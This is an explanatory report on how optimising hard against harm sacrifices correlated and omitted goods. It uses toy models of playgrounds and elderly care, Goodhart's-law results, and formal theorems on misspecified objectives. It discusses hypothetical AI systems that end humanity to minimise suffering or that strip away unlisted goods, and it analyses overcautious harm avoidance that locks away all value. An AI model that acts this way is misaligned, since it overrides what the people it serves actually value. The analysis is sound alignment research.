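# What strong optimisation against harm does to the things people value

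## Harm, goods and the weight between them

An objective is the rule an agent uses to rank outcomes and choose among its options. When the rule puts preventing harm above everything else, the top-ranked outcome can contain very little, because much of what makes lives good also exposes people to harm. The standard example comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the dominant textbook on artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reproduces the passage. Russell and Norvig imagine a machine whose score falls as human suffering adds up over time. People will find a way to suffer even in paradise, they remark, so the machine's best decision is to end the human race as soon as possible.

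The urgency comes from adding up suffering over time. Suppose that a near-perfect world still contains one unit of suffering a year, and that ending humanity would cause fifty units, once. From its fifty-first year, the near-perfect world has the larger total, which keeps growing while the empty world's stays at fifty. Each year of delay in ending humanity adds another unit. The sum leaves out the happiness in the near-perfect world, which is also why philosophers use this case as an objection to ethical theories that count only suffering.

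Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, restate the example while arguing that international law obliges states to regulate AI. They set it beside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper-clip maker, which turns everything within reach, including people, into paper clips, and an AI told to make children smile that sews smiles onto babies' faces. They admit that such stories are cartoonish. Russell's example differs importantly from Bostrom's in its goal and in why people die. Nobody needs that many paper clips, and the people in Bostrom's story die because they are made of useful material. Many decent people would support the goal of minimising suffering, and the machine in Russell's example achieves it by killing people.

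### The basic terms

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, uses "agent" for anything that perceives and acts, including people, companies, nations, thermostats and robots. By this definition, an anxious parent and a hospital's legal department are also agents, even if neither has ever written down an objective.

Goods are whatever makes lives or the world better, such as love, freedom, achievement and pleasure. Harm is whatever makes lives or the world worse, and in Russell's example only suffering counts. Calling an outcome harmful also requires a baseline to compare it with. Russell's machine uses zero suffering as its baseline, so a painless death counts as no harm. If the baseline is the life the person would otherwise have had, the same death is an enormous harm.

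Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely an agent searches for the option that scores best on its objective. A relief worker whose whole objective was to minimise human suffering would still choose among blankets, clinics and soup. Ending the human race would score better than any of them, but she doesn't consider it and couldn't bring it about. Her objective is identical to the one in the textbook, but it does no damage because she searches few options and has little power.

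Most written objectives are proxies, simplified stand-ins for what people value. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argues that a system optimising over many variables, with an objective that depends on only some of them, will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad. In the suffering example, the objective's only term is suffering. It has no separate terms for love, freedom or the number of people alive, and that number goes to zero.

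None of this requires malice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes such a system as performing a powerful search for whatever best meets the formal objective. It also considers the objection that such a clever machine would know what people meant. The machine might well know, and could correctly predict that everyone would be appalled, but this would not change its behaviour, because its score does not count disapproval. Druzin and colleagues instead attribute much of the trouble to a poor grasp of context. They give the example of Amelia Bedelia, the housekeeper in a children's story who hears "put the lights out", unscrews the bulbs and leaves them on the doorstep. Better comprehension would help only a system that, like her, is trying to please, which Russell's machine is not.

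The example still depends on an objective that stays fixed, a search wide enough to reach the terrible option, and the power to carry it out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also attributes the danger to optimisation rather than hatred, but adds that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention, because much depends on the objective and the environment. Russell is more worried about machines with fixed objectives. He argues that once they leave the laboratory, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes instead to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want. He told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, that what people ask for is only evidence of what they want. A machine built this way would treat the instruction "minimise suffering"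 as such evidence rather than as a fixed objective.

### Three ways to write "avoid harm above all"

There is more than one way to turn the instruction "harm comes first" into a rule that ranks options. Suppose a town council has four designs for a playground. Option A has tall climbing frames and a fast slide, B has lower ones, C has rubber matting and little to climb, and D keeps the playground locked. The numbers for goods (the fun, and what the children learn) and for harm (the injuries) are invented. The four columns on the right show each option's score when the rule is goods minus λ times harm.

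| Option | Goods | Harm | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 7 | 4 | −8 | −26 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5 | −1 | −10 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four options lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which nobody can improve one valued thing without making another worse. In the table, an option with more goods always has more harm, so we may call them correlated goods. So no option is simply a mistake, and any disagreement among the rules is about how much harm to accept for more goods.

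λ is the penalty weight, the number of units of goods that the objective will give up to remove one unit of harm. Moving from A to B gives up 2 units of goods and removes 3 of harm, which pays once λ passes two thirds. From B to C the price is 3 units of goods for 2 of harm, so λ has to pass 1.5. The last step, from C to D, gives up 5 units of goods for a single unit of harm, and pays only when λ is above 5. An agent that maximises this score therefore picks A for λ below 0.67, B from there up to 1.5, C up to 5, and D beyond it.

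Subtracting one total from the other makes an assumption about values. *Preferences and Utility*, part of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calls a utility additive when it is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature of the outcome, and notes that this assumes "additive independence". For the playground, this means that a unit of fun is worth the same however many injuries come with it. That is often roughly true, and it makes the arithmetic easy.

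The instruction can also be written as a constraint, which sets a ceiling on harm and ranks the options within it by goods alone. With a ceiling of 3, the council rules out A and takes B, the best of the remaining options. The rule ignores how far an option is above or below the ceiling. If a surveyor finds that B's harm is really 3.1, the council has to reject B and take C. A fifth design with B's goods and only 1 unit of harm would rank no higher than B, although everybody would prefer it. The choice therefore depends on the height of the ceiling, and a ceiling of 0 leaves only the locked gate.

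Lexical priority is the strictest form. Even the smallest reduction in harm outweighs any amount of goods, so goods only break ties. This makes D the choice, since it has the least harm. Goods can still affect the result. If the council could also lay a plain lawn with 4 units of goods and no harm, the lawn would rank above the gate under lexical priority.

Few people give lexical priority to harm in general, but some accept a narrower version. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe a widespread intuition that no amount of happiness can counterbalance suffering as severe as torture. They find it in the idea that minor pains never add up to something worse than torture, and suggest that it may also lie behind absolute moral bans on torture. Which harms have priority matters as much as how strict the priority is. In the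 playground case, the narrower version leads the council to build A rather than D. Grazed knees and broken wrists are not torture, so the four designs tie on the harm that has priority, and the council chooses between them by their goods.

The three forms can be hard to tell apart on this table. A penalty weight of 6, a ceiling of 0 and lexical priority all lead to D, and a weight of 1 agrees with a ceiling of 3. Their choices can differ when the options change, because enough goods can outweigh some harm even under a high penalty weight. If we add a design with 100 units of goods and a hundredth of a unit of harm, an agent with λ at 6 chooses it, since it scores 99.94, and would keep choosing it over D until λ passed 10,000. Under lexical priority, the agent still chooses D and the gate stays locked.

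D, the empty option, wins even though nobody intended it to. A councillor who sets λ at 6 means that injuries to children matter a great deal, and the rule contains nothing about closing playgrounds. But D always scores zero, and the other three designs all score below zero once λ exceeds 5, the best ratio of goods to harm among them. A councillor might therefore think of moving the weight from 4.9 to 5.1 as fine tuning, but that change is enough to make D win.

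### Suffering risk and extinction risk

If the table described the whole future instead of a playground, D would be extinction. Much writing on the long-term future treats extinction as the worst that can happen and discusses it as an existential risk, Bostrom's term for a risk that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Sotala and Gloor define a separate category, suffering risks or s-risks, as risks whose bad outcome would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far.

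*S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) distinguishes extinction from suffering risks by how many individuals an event affects and how bad it is for each of them. A fatal car crash kills a handful of people. Extinction is as bad for each individual, but it affects everyone and all future generations, and it removes everything valuable. A suffering risk is worse because it removes what is valuable and also adds things that people would do anything to avoid. If goods and harm are scored separately, extinction scores zero on both, while the outcome of a suffering risk might score zero for goods and a million for harm.

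The claim that anything lies below zero needs support. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey in which a majority of seriously ill hospital patients rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and confinement to bed as worse than death. They concede that the patients were predicting how such a life would feel, and also point to people who have chosen euthanasia over living on. This is decent evidence that some lives can seem worse than no life to the people who face them, but it doesn't show how likely whole civilisations are to end up in that condition.

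A suffering risk need not make the future bad on balance. Sotala and Gloor distinguish astronomical suffering outcomes from net suffering outcomes. In the first, a small share of a vast population suffers more than all of Earth's history did. In the second, predominantly unhappy lives outnumber predominantly happy ones at some point in time. Their gravest case is a pan-generational net suffering outcome, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives an example of the mildest kind, an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy, but there would be more unhappy beings than at any time in history. The Center counts this as a suffering risk but not an existential one, because most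 of the future's potential is intact.

Whether such a future is better than an empty one depends on λ, the penalty weight. The Center uses the term "normative exchange rate" for the same weight, defined as the amount of happiness that can counterbalance a given amount of suffering according to one's values. It argues that preventing extinction is good by those values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is greater than that rate. This is the same comparison that led to the playground closing at λ = 5. If every being in the Center's example counts equally, λ would have to exceed ten billion before the empty future scored higher. Under lexical priority, the empty future is better however much happiness the other contains.

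Giving harm a very low weight is also dangerous. Daniel points out that a paper-clip maker might cause suffering on a huge scale without aiming to, for instance by running worker programs in which pain steers behaviour, much as it teaches people not to touch a hot plate. Its objective has no term for suffering, so its λ is zero. Russell's machine, whose objective has a term only for suffering, would empty the world, and neither outcome requires anyone to have wished for it.

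### Three questions

We can work out mathematically what goods an agent gives up as the weight on harm rises and the search widens, without deciding whether the sacrifice is wrong.

If the council had a design with 10 units of goods and no harm, all three forms of the rule would choose it and nobody would lose anything. Russell and Norvig remark that people suffer even in paradise, which amounts to saying that no such design exists for human life. Their example depends on this half-sentence remark, which is a claim about how people live and could turn out to be truer of some goods than of others.

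Neither the mathematics nor the facts about human life settle how much weight suffering deserves. Someone may accept every number in the table, hold that λ should be above 5, and conclude that the gate should stay locked. Anyone who is repelled by that conclusion has learned that their own λ is below 5, or that they do not value things by subtracting one total from another.

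## What a rising penalty on harm does to correlated goods

The playground council example had four designs and invented numbers. An agent that searches widely may face thousands of options, and what it gives up then depends on how goods and harm vary across them. This report uses a small statistical model to calculate this. The calculation is original, and its figures describe the model rather than any measured set of choices.

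### Choosing the best of a thousand options

Each option has a number G for its goods and a number H for its harm. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A negative G therefore means fewer goods than average, not a life worse than none. The correlation between G and H is ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. When ρ is positive, the goods are correlated goods, like those of the playground. The agent looks at n options and takes the one with the highest score, S = G − λH.

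The score S combines two normal variables, so it is normal too, with an average of 0. Its variance is 1 from the goods plus λ² from the weighted harm, minus 2λρ because goods and harm partly cancel when they rise together. Its standard deviation is therefore √(1 + λ² − 2λρ).

The expected winning score is z times the standard deviation of S, where z is the expected value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of z depends only on n, and is about 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

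It remains to work out what the winning score consists of. With normal variables, the expected G of an option with score S is S times the covariance of G and S, divided by the variance of S. That covariance is 1 − λρ, and the covariance of H and S is ρ − λ. Putting in the winning score gives:

expected goods = z(1 − λρ) / √(1 + λ² − 2λρ)

expected harm = z(ρ − λ) / √(1 + λ² − 2λρ)

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study an agent that maximises a proxy equal to the true goal plus a discrepancy, where both are normally distributed and may be correlated. If we take G as the goal and −λH as the discrepancy, their lemma gives the same ratio of goods to score as the first formula. They prove it for a goal that varies more than the discrepancy, which here means λ below 1. In that range 1 − λρ is always positive, so a wider search always brings more goods,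 but this may not hold for larger λ.

Here are the results for ρ = 0.5 and a thousand options. The last column divides the goods lost since the row above by the harm removed.

| λ | Goods | Harm | Goods lost per unit of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 1.62 | |
| 1 | 1.62 | −1.62 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.81 | 1.4 |
| 5 | −1.06 | −3.18 | 2.8 |
| limit | −1.62 | −3.24 | 9.6 |

An agent that ignores harm gets excellent goods and more harm than about 95 per cent of the options. At λ = 2, the option it chooses from a thousand has, on average, no better goods than one picked at random. At higher λ, it does worse than a random pick on goods. In the limit, it takes the least harmful option, as lexical priority requires. No two options tie exactly on harm in this model, so goods never decide the choice, and the chosen option has fewer goods on average than about 95 per cent of the options.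 Individual choices vary around these averages, but the least harmful of the thousand has above-average goods only about one time in thirty.

An option with one more unit of goods gains one point for them, but it also has, on average, ρ more units of harm, which lowers its score by λρ points. Once λ exceeds 1/ρ, options with more goods therefore score lower on average. The agent passes over them because of the harm that usually comes with them, even though G adds to the score at every value of λ.

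Searching over more options raises the expected goods when λ is below the turning point and lowers them when it is above. At λ = 1, going from ten options to ten thousand raises the expected goods from 0.77 to 1.93. At λ = 5, the same change lowers them from −0.50 to −1.26. An overweighted harm term may therefore look almost harmless in a weak agent that searches few options.

### The price of the last unit of harm

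When plotted, the pairs in the table lie on a smooth arc, part of an ellipse around the cloud of options. The arc is the model's Pareto frontier, averaged over many sets of a thousand. Along it, less harm always means fewer goods. At any point on the arc, the rate at which goods are lost per unit of harm removed is exactly λ, because the agent keeps giving up goods until removing another unit of harm would mean losing more than λ of them.

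So as the weight rises, the agent gives up more goods for each unit of harm it removes. From λ = 0 to λ = 1, it gives up 1.62 units of goods and removes 3.24 units of harm. From λ = 1 to λ = 2, it gives up another 1.62 units of goods but removes only 1.19 of harm. From λ = 2 to the limit, it gives up a further 1.62 and removes only 0.43. People who have watched a safety rule grow stricter may recognise the pattern, though the model isn't evidence that real rules follow this curve.

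Whether the last 0.43 is worth pursuing depends on who is judging. Someone whose own penalty weight is 1 would value the choice in the limit at −1.62 + 3.24 = 1.62, which is half of the 3.24 they could have had but more than the 0 they would expect from a random option. Someone whose own weight is 0.25 would value the same choice at −0.81, which is worse than choosing at random. Anyone whose own weight is lower than the correlation ρ would prefer a random option to the least harmful one.

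### Compromises that no weight can reach

The model's frontier bulges outwards, so each increase in the penalty weight λ moves the choice a little further along it. If a frontier curves inwards instead, raising λ has a quite different effect.

Suppose a second town has three options: tall climbing frames with 10 units of goods and 6 of harm, a half-height set with 4 and 3, or a locked gate with 0 and 0. The half-height set bores the older children and still breaks wrists, but it is on the frontier because the only option with more goods also has more harm. The tall frames beat it whenever λ is below 2, and the gate beats it whenever λ is above 1.33, so it is never the best choice. At about λ = 1.67, the best choice switches from the tall frames to the gate, and the town's goods drop from 10 units to 0.

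A straight line from the gate to the tall frames passes through 5 units of goods at 3 of harm. The half-height set has only 4 units of goods at that level of harm, so it lies below the line. Maximising a weighted sum of goods and harm therefore never selects it, because either the gate or the tall frames scores higher at every value of λ.

The mathematics of choosing among several objectives confirms this. With positive weights, the option with the best weighted sum always lies on the frontier, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains. The converse, that every option on the frontier is best under some set of weights, holds only under a convexity condition, roughly that the frontier has no dents. That paper concerns the layout of material in engineered structures, where the condition usually fails. According to *An Extension of the Non-Inferior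 Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023), a set of weights can find an option only if a straight line, or a plane when there are more objectives, can touch the frontier at that option with every other option on one side. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes that a weighted sum finds only the two ends of a frontier that curves inwards all the way along.

This limit comes from adding the scores together, and other rules avoid it. A ceiling of 3 on harm would select the half-height set. So would the weighted Chebyshev rule, with suitable weights, which judges each option by its largest weighted shortfall. If a unit of harm counts as 1.5 and a unit of missing goods as 1, measured from the 10 that the tall frames provide, the largest shortfalls are 9 for the tall frames, 6 for the half-height set and 10 for the gate. The rule selects the half-height set because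 6 is the lowest. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses this rule because varying its weights can recover the whole frontier, including its dents.

Skipping the half-height set, as a weighted sum does, may still be the right choice if the town has two sites. Tall frames on one site and a locked gate on the other give 10 units of goods for 6 of harm, while half-height sets on both give 8 for the same harm. With a single site, the town can't combine tall frames and a locked gate in this way.

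### An objective that includes every good

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how badly things could turn out if someone managed the difficult task of naming everything people value and got only the exchange rates between those things wrong.

Cross and colleagues describe each state of the world by a list of attributes, which are things people want more of. Harm is included with its sign reversed, as safety. They assume that human value and the agent's objective are both continuous functions that rise whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. They call such an objective a tradeoff proxy, since it can differ from human value only in how much of one attribute makes up for the loss of another. Objectives that leave out a good altogether are a separate problem. An agent that weights harm at λ = 5, working for people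 who weight it at 1, has a tradeoff proxy.

They represent optimisation as a shift of probability towards the states that the agent's objective ranks highest. As the agent's power grows without limit, all the probability moves to states whose scores are arbitrarily close to the maximum. They call an objective "η-catastrophic" if expected human value in this limit is at or below a level η, wherever the agent starts and however it optimises. They prove that, when the attributes have upper and lower limits, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if people value some point on the Pareto frontier at η or less. A strong enough agent will therefore take people to the frontier point they like least if its objective has certain wrong exchange rates between attributes.

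One half of the proof shows that the agent's objective must peak on the frontier. From anywhere else, the agent could score higher by getting more of one attribute without losing any other. If the objective is η-catastrophic, people must value that peak at η or less. The other half starts with any frontier point that people dislike. No feasible state has more of one attribute and at least as much of the rest, so the space beyond the point is empty. Cross and colleagues construct a surface that runs through that space and touches the feasible states only at the chosen point. They then build a continuous objective that rises with every attribute and has this surface as a contour. The point is the objective's unique maximum, so a strong agent moves all the probability there. Unlike the ruler, the contour can bend, so it can also pick out an option in a dent.

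Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Training has made it care about the number of meals served and about customer satisfaction, and it has accurate figures for both. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. The feasible combinations of meals and satisfaction have a curved edge, and every point on that edge is optimal for some proxy that trades one off against the other. At one end, the agent serves as many meals as it can and no satisfaction is left, even though more satisfaction would always have raised its objective.

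How bad the worst frontier point is depends on the frontier. In the earlier table, someone with a weight of 1 values both ends of the arc at 1.62, and no other weight the agent might have gives them a lower value on average. Cross and colleagues show that total disaster, in which the agent ends at the worst feasible state, requires some state to be neither better nor worse than any other on all attributes at once, which they call possible but not very natural. The council's original four designs meet this condition. A parent with λ = 0.5 ranks the locked gate last, and an agent with λ = 6 ranks it first. But if the council could also leave the site covered in broken glass, with no fun and 7 units of harm, the gate would no longer be the worst option. The real world has plenty of options that, like this one, are bad on every attribute.

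The same paper also considers objectives that agree with human values almost everywhere. In a railway example, two switches give four possible settings, and the agent values three of them as people do. The fourth causes a collision, which people value at 0 and the agent values at 1, so a strong agent chooses it. In a world that varies continuously, Cross and colleagues can always build a totally catastrophic objective, however small the share of states on which it may differ from human value. They do this by adding a narrow spike to human value at its worst point. Testing on sampled states would probably miss the spike. They admit that this construction is not particularly natural either.

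Their main caveat is that all of these results show only that catastrophic objectives exist among those that pass a given test, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might yield. An obvious candidate gives simpler objectives a higher probability, but simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe the objectives, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any given objective as high or as low as one likes. They still take the results as a reason to limit optimisation pressure, for instance by using agents that choose at random among good-enough options.

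*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a stronger theorem, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising the expected value of a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A companion result is that, however little information people supply, there is a proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the present state of affairs. Both results depend on how capable or constrained the agent is. The selection model similarly depends on how wide the search is, but there a wider search does damage only when λ is above 1/ρ.

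### Other correlations

The loss of goods in the first table depends on a correlation of 0.5. The next table gives the expected goods for other correlations, again with a thousand options.

| λ | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.62 | 2.29 | 2.81 |
| 2 | −2.19 | 0 | 1.45 | 2.45 |
| 5 | −2.75 | −1.06 | 0.64 | 2.04 |
| limit | −2.92 | −1.62 | 0 | 1.62 |

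If goods and harm are unrelated, even lexical priority on avoiding harm leaves the agent with average goods, because its search neither raises nor lowers them. If the correlation is negative, the least harmful options tend to be good ones, and an agent that looks only at harm still does well. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that when two normally distributed quantities are positively correlated and we can see only one, choosing the option with the most of that one will probably give us a great deal of the other. Low harm can serve as the visible quantity. Anyone who argues that strong harm avoidance ruins lives must therefore show that the goods in question come with harm.

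A correlation is also only a single number, and it can mislead outside the normal model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example with zero correlation. True value follows a standard normal distribution. The error in the agent's score has a variance of 4 for options whose true value is within one unit of the average, and is zero for all others. An extremely high score then nearly always comes from a large error on a middling option. The expected true value of the agent's choice stays within one unit of the average, however high a score the agent demands. In the normal model with zero correlation and any finite λ, the expected true value would keep rising as the agent demanded a higher score.

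### Heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values occur much more often than under a normal curve, as with financial returns. When the sum of two such quantities is very large, usually one is enormous and the other is ordinary. The agent's score is a sum of goods and weighted safety, so it matters which has the heavier upper tail.

If safety has a heavy tail and is independent of goods, the highest-scoring options have extraordinarily little harm but only ordinary goods. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the expected goods return to the average as the agent grows more selective. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the case in which the goal and the discrepancy between score and goal both follow power laws, a common type of heavy tail. Among the best-scoring options, the score tracks the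 goal very closely if the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes negatively correlated with it if the discrepancy does. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression from useful optimisation to useless and then harmful optimisation. Multiplying harm by λ doesn't change the exponent of a power law, so in these cases the weight matters less in the long run than the shape of the tails.

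When the discrepancy depends on the goal, the outcome can be far worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. As selection tightens, the expected goal falls without limit. In a milder example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, goods can't go below zero, and options with hardly any goods have the widest range of safety. With one setting of their formula, doubling the agent's required score cuts the expected goods to a quarter. The locked gate fits this example, because a place with no activity can be safer than any active one.

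El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it shows, an effect the measure underestimates. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure achieved 986 on the goal, while the best available achieved 56,539. They acknowledge that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how little we can infer from a strong correlation across all options about the one that scores highest on the measure.

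There is little evidence on how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. In a sample of 16,000 generated texts, one reward model's scores looked roughly normal. But earlier experiments had found that optimising too hard for such scores lowers the quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because error and quality are not independent, though they can't rule out heavy tails that their search missed. If they are right, dependence can do damage even when the tails are light, as it does in the selection model.

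A normal curve is also open to objection as a model of harm, because it lets H fall without limit, whereas a playground can't have fewer than zero injuries. If harm can't fall below zero, no option's score can exceed its goods, so an option with a score of 50 has at least 50 units of goods, whatever the weight and the correlation. As with the four playground designs, the agent then chooses an empty option only if it finds no option whose goods exceed λ times its harm. Heavy-tailed goods make the agent more likely to find one, but they don't help under lexical priority.

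### Options that break the correlation

A correlation describes one set of options, and an inventive agent can add to that set. Suppose somebody develops a surface that makes tall climbing frames safe, adding one option with goods of 2 and harm of −4 to the original thousand. The agent would almost always choose it at every weight in the first table except 0, and with λ = 5 its goods would rise from −1.06 to 2. Adjusting λ could not have produced that much safety and that many goods together.

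The added option could equally have goods of −6 and harm of −4. The normal model would almost never produce such an option in a thousand draws, but an agent that builds its own options isn't limited to draws. On average, this option scores lower than the best of the thousand at λ = 5 and higher once λ passes about 6. In Russell and Norvig's example, the machine chooses an option of this kind when it ends the human race.

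*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "change in regime" for the way a relation can fail outside the range in which people observed it. Wind speed, for example, rises with height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The paper separates this from causal failures, in which acting on the world alters the relation. A planner who fills a valley with windmills based on its wind records will change the wind. On a playground, more children means more fun and more injuries, which alone could produce a positive ρ. Admitting fewer children would reduce both, while softer ground would reduce only the injuries. We can't tell from the correlation which of these the agent will find.

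For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a positive correlation among reference cases as limited evidence and recommends that designers test a proxy under the selection and interventions it will actually guide. It also says that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation pressure. The two invented options support this, since one made the agent's choice much better and the other made it much worse.

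The model also assumes that the agent knows G and H exactly. Arbital's account of the optimizer's curse gives an example where the agent has only estimates. Five options are worth 10 each, with estimates typically off by 2, and five others are worth −20 each, with estimates typically off by 100. The agent will probably choose one of the bad options, because their values are more likely to be greatly overestimated. An agent minimising harm will likewise favour options whose harm it has underestimated. Suppose its estimates contain an independent error with the same variance as harm, and it chooses the lowest of a thousand estimates. On average, it expects harm of −4.58 and gets −2.29. Half of the expected reduction in harm doesn't happen, but with ρ at 0.5 the goods do fall, to −1.15.

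## Goods that the objective leaves out

A wrong penalty weight is a mistake about goods that the objective includes, but many instructions to prevent harm include no goods at all. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study what happens to omitted goods when everything people value draws on the same limited resources.

### A shared budget

Their model, like that of Cross and colleagues, describes each state of the world by a list of attributes that people want more of. True value rises with every attribute, but so does cost. A state is possible only if its cost stays within a fixed budget and no attribute is below its own minimum. People give an agent an objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest, perhaps because the full list is too long to write down. The agent then keeps changing the world until the objective is as high as possible.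 The model does not specify how the agent does this, so the main results apply to any method of optimisation.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space by requiring that the squares of the four attributes sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with plenty of diversity and well-being. As it optimises the objective, true value rises for a while, levels off and then drops below where it began. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes, so the designers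 couldn't have avoided it by choosing a different pair.

If the objective is revenue plus quality, and no attribute can go below 0, the agent ends with about 7.1 of each and 0 of every other attribute. The total is 14.1, whereas 5 of every attribute would have totalled 20. This is a toy calculation to illustrate the mechanism, not a measurement of any real platform.

### A budget with only safety in the objective

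The same budget can show what happens when the objective includes only safety. Suppose a care service plans the days of an elderly man who lives alone, with steep stairs and no alarm. The value of his life is the sum of his safety, his autonomy, his closeness to other people and the challenge he finds in his days. None of these can go below 0, and because staff hours and money are limited, their squares can again sum to at most 100. He starts with 2 units of safety and 5 of each of the others. The numbers are invented. The last column shows how many units of the other goods he loses at that point for each further unit of safety.

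| Safety | Each of the other three | Total | Price of more safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | |

The first 3 units of added safety take nothing from his other goods, because his original life used only 79 of the 100 units of budget, and they bring him to the best life the budget allows. After that, the service can make him safer only by taking hours and money from the other three goods. In the table, these cuts are assumed to be equal. The service's objective keeps rising as safety increases, but his total drops below the original 17 once safety passes about 8.8. Raising safety from 9 to 10 removes 7.5 units of other goods.

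In the selection model, the agent passed over good options because they tended to bring harm. Here, other goods can be lost even when they are harmless. A weekly game of chess with a neighbour could be perfectly safe, and the service would still cancel it because the hour spent driving him there could be used to check the handrails.

### Why the omitted goods fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 covers any objective that is continuous, rises with every attribute it includes, and leaves out at least one. If the world settles into a final state under such an objective, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state.

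To see why, suppose the world has settled and one omitted attribute, say closeness, is still above its minimum. The agent could lower closeness slightly without changing its score, since the objective doesn't depend on closeness. That would free some of the budget, which the agent could use to increase safety and raise its score. So the state wasn't the best available, and the agent would not have stopped there. The same argument applies to every other omitted attribute.

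The proof holds only if each omitted good uses resources that could go to a named one. A reader pointed out in a comment on *On the fragility of values* that things nobody is maximising may still appear in large quantities, as carbon dioxide does in the modern economy. If the man's neighbour notices when he is ill, some closeness comes with safety, and cutting it would make him less safe, so the proof fails for that much closeness. The proof also assumes that more of a named good always raises the objective. A service whose objective stopped rising at 5 units of safety would have no reason to cut anything to provide more.

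Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result isn't surprising and that the final state may not even be bad. Their Theorem 2 shows that it can be as bad as one likes if, for every level of value, the set of states within the budget and at or above that level, ignoring the minimums, is compact. Roughly, this means that if the world moves far enough in any direction, it will either go over budget or drop below that level.

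If the compactness condition holds, then for any level of value, however low, an agent optimising an incomplete objective of the same kind will end at or below that level, provided that at least one attribute the objective omits has a low enough minimum. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

The proof extends the previous one. Because the set is compact, one of its states scores highest on the agent's objective. Lowering the omitted attribute slightly in that state frees resources to raise a named one. The new state scores higher than anything in the set, so it must lie outside the set. It is still within the resource limit, so its value must be below the chosen level. An agent that keeps raising its score will eventually reach scores that only states below that level can provide.

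Compactness is plausible when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds, under some further assumptions, if the value added by one more unit of budget shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example where it fails. The amounts of two goods may sum to at most 5, and a unit of the second is always worth twice as much as a unit of the first. An agent that maximises only the second good does no damage, because replacing the first with the second always increases total value.

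### When the loss is real

Neth's main criticism is that Theorem 2 shows only that true value would fall if some omitted good could sink low enough, and perhaps it can't. He imagines a world whose value is happiness plus beauty. The budget requires 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty to be at most 20, and neither can go below 0. The best state has about 3.32 of each. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world starts with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, an agent with the same objective and budget raises its value from 4 to 4.25.

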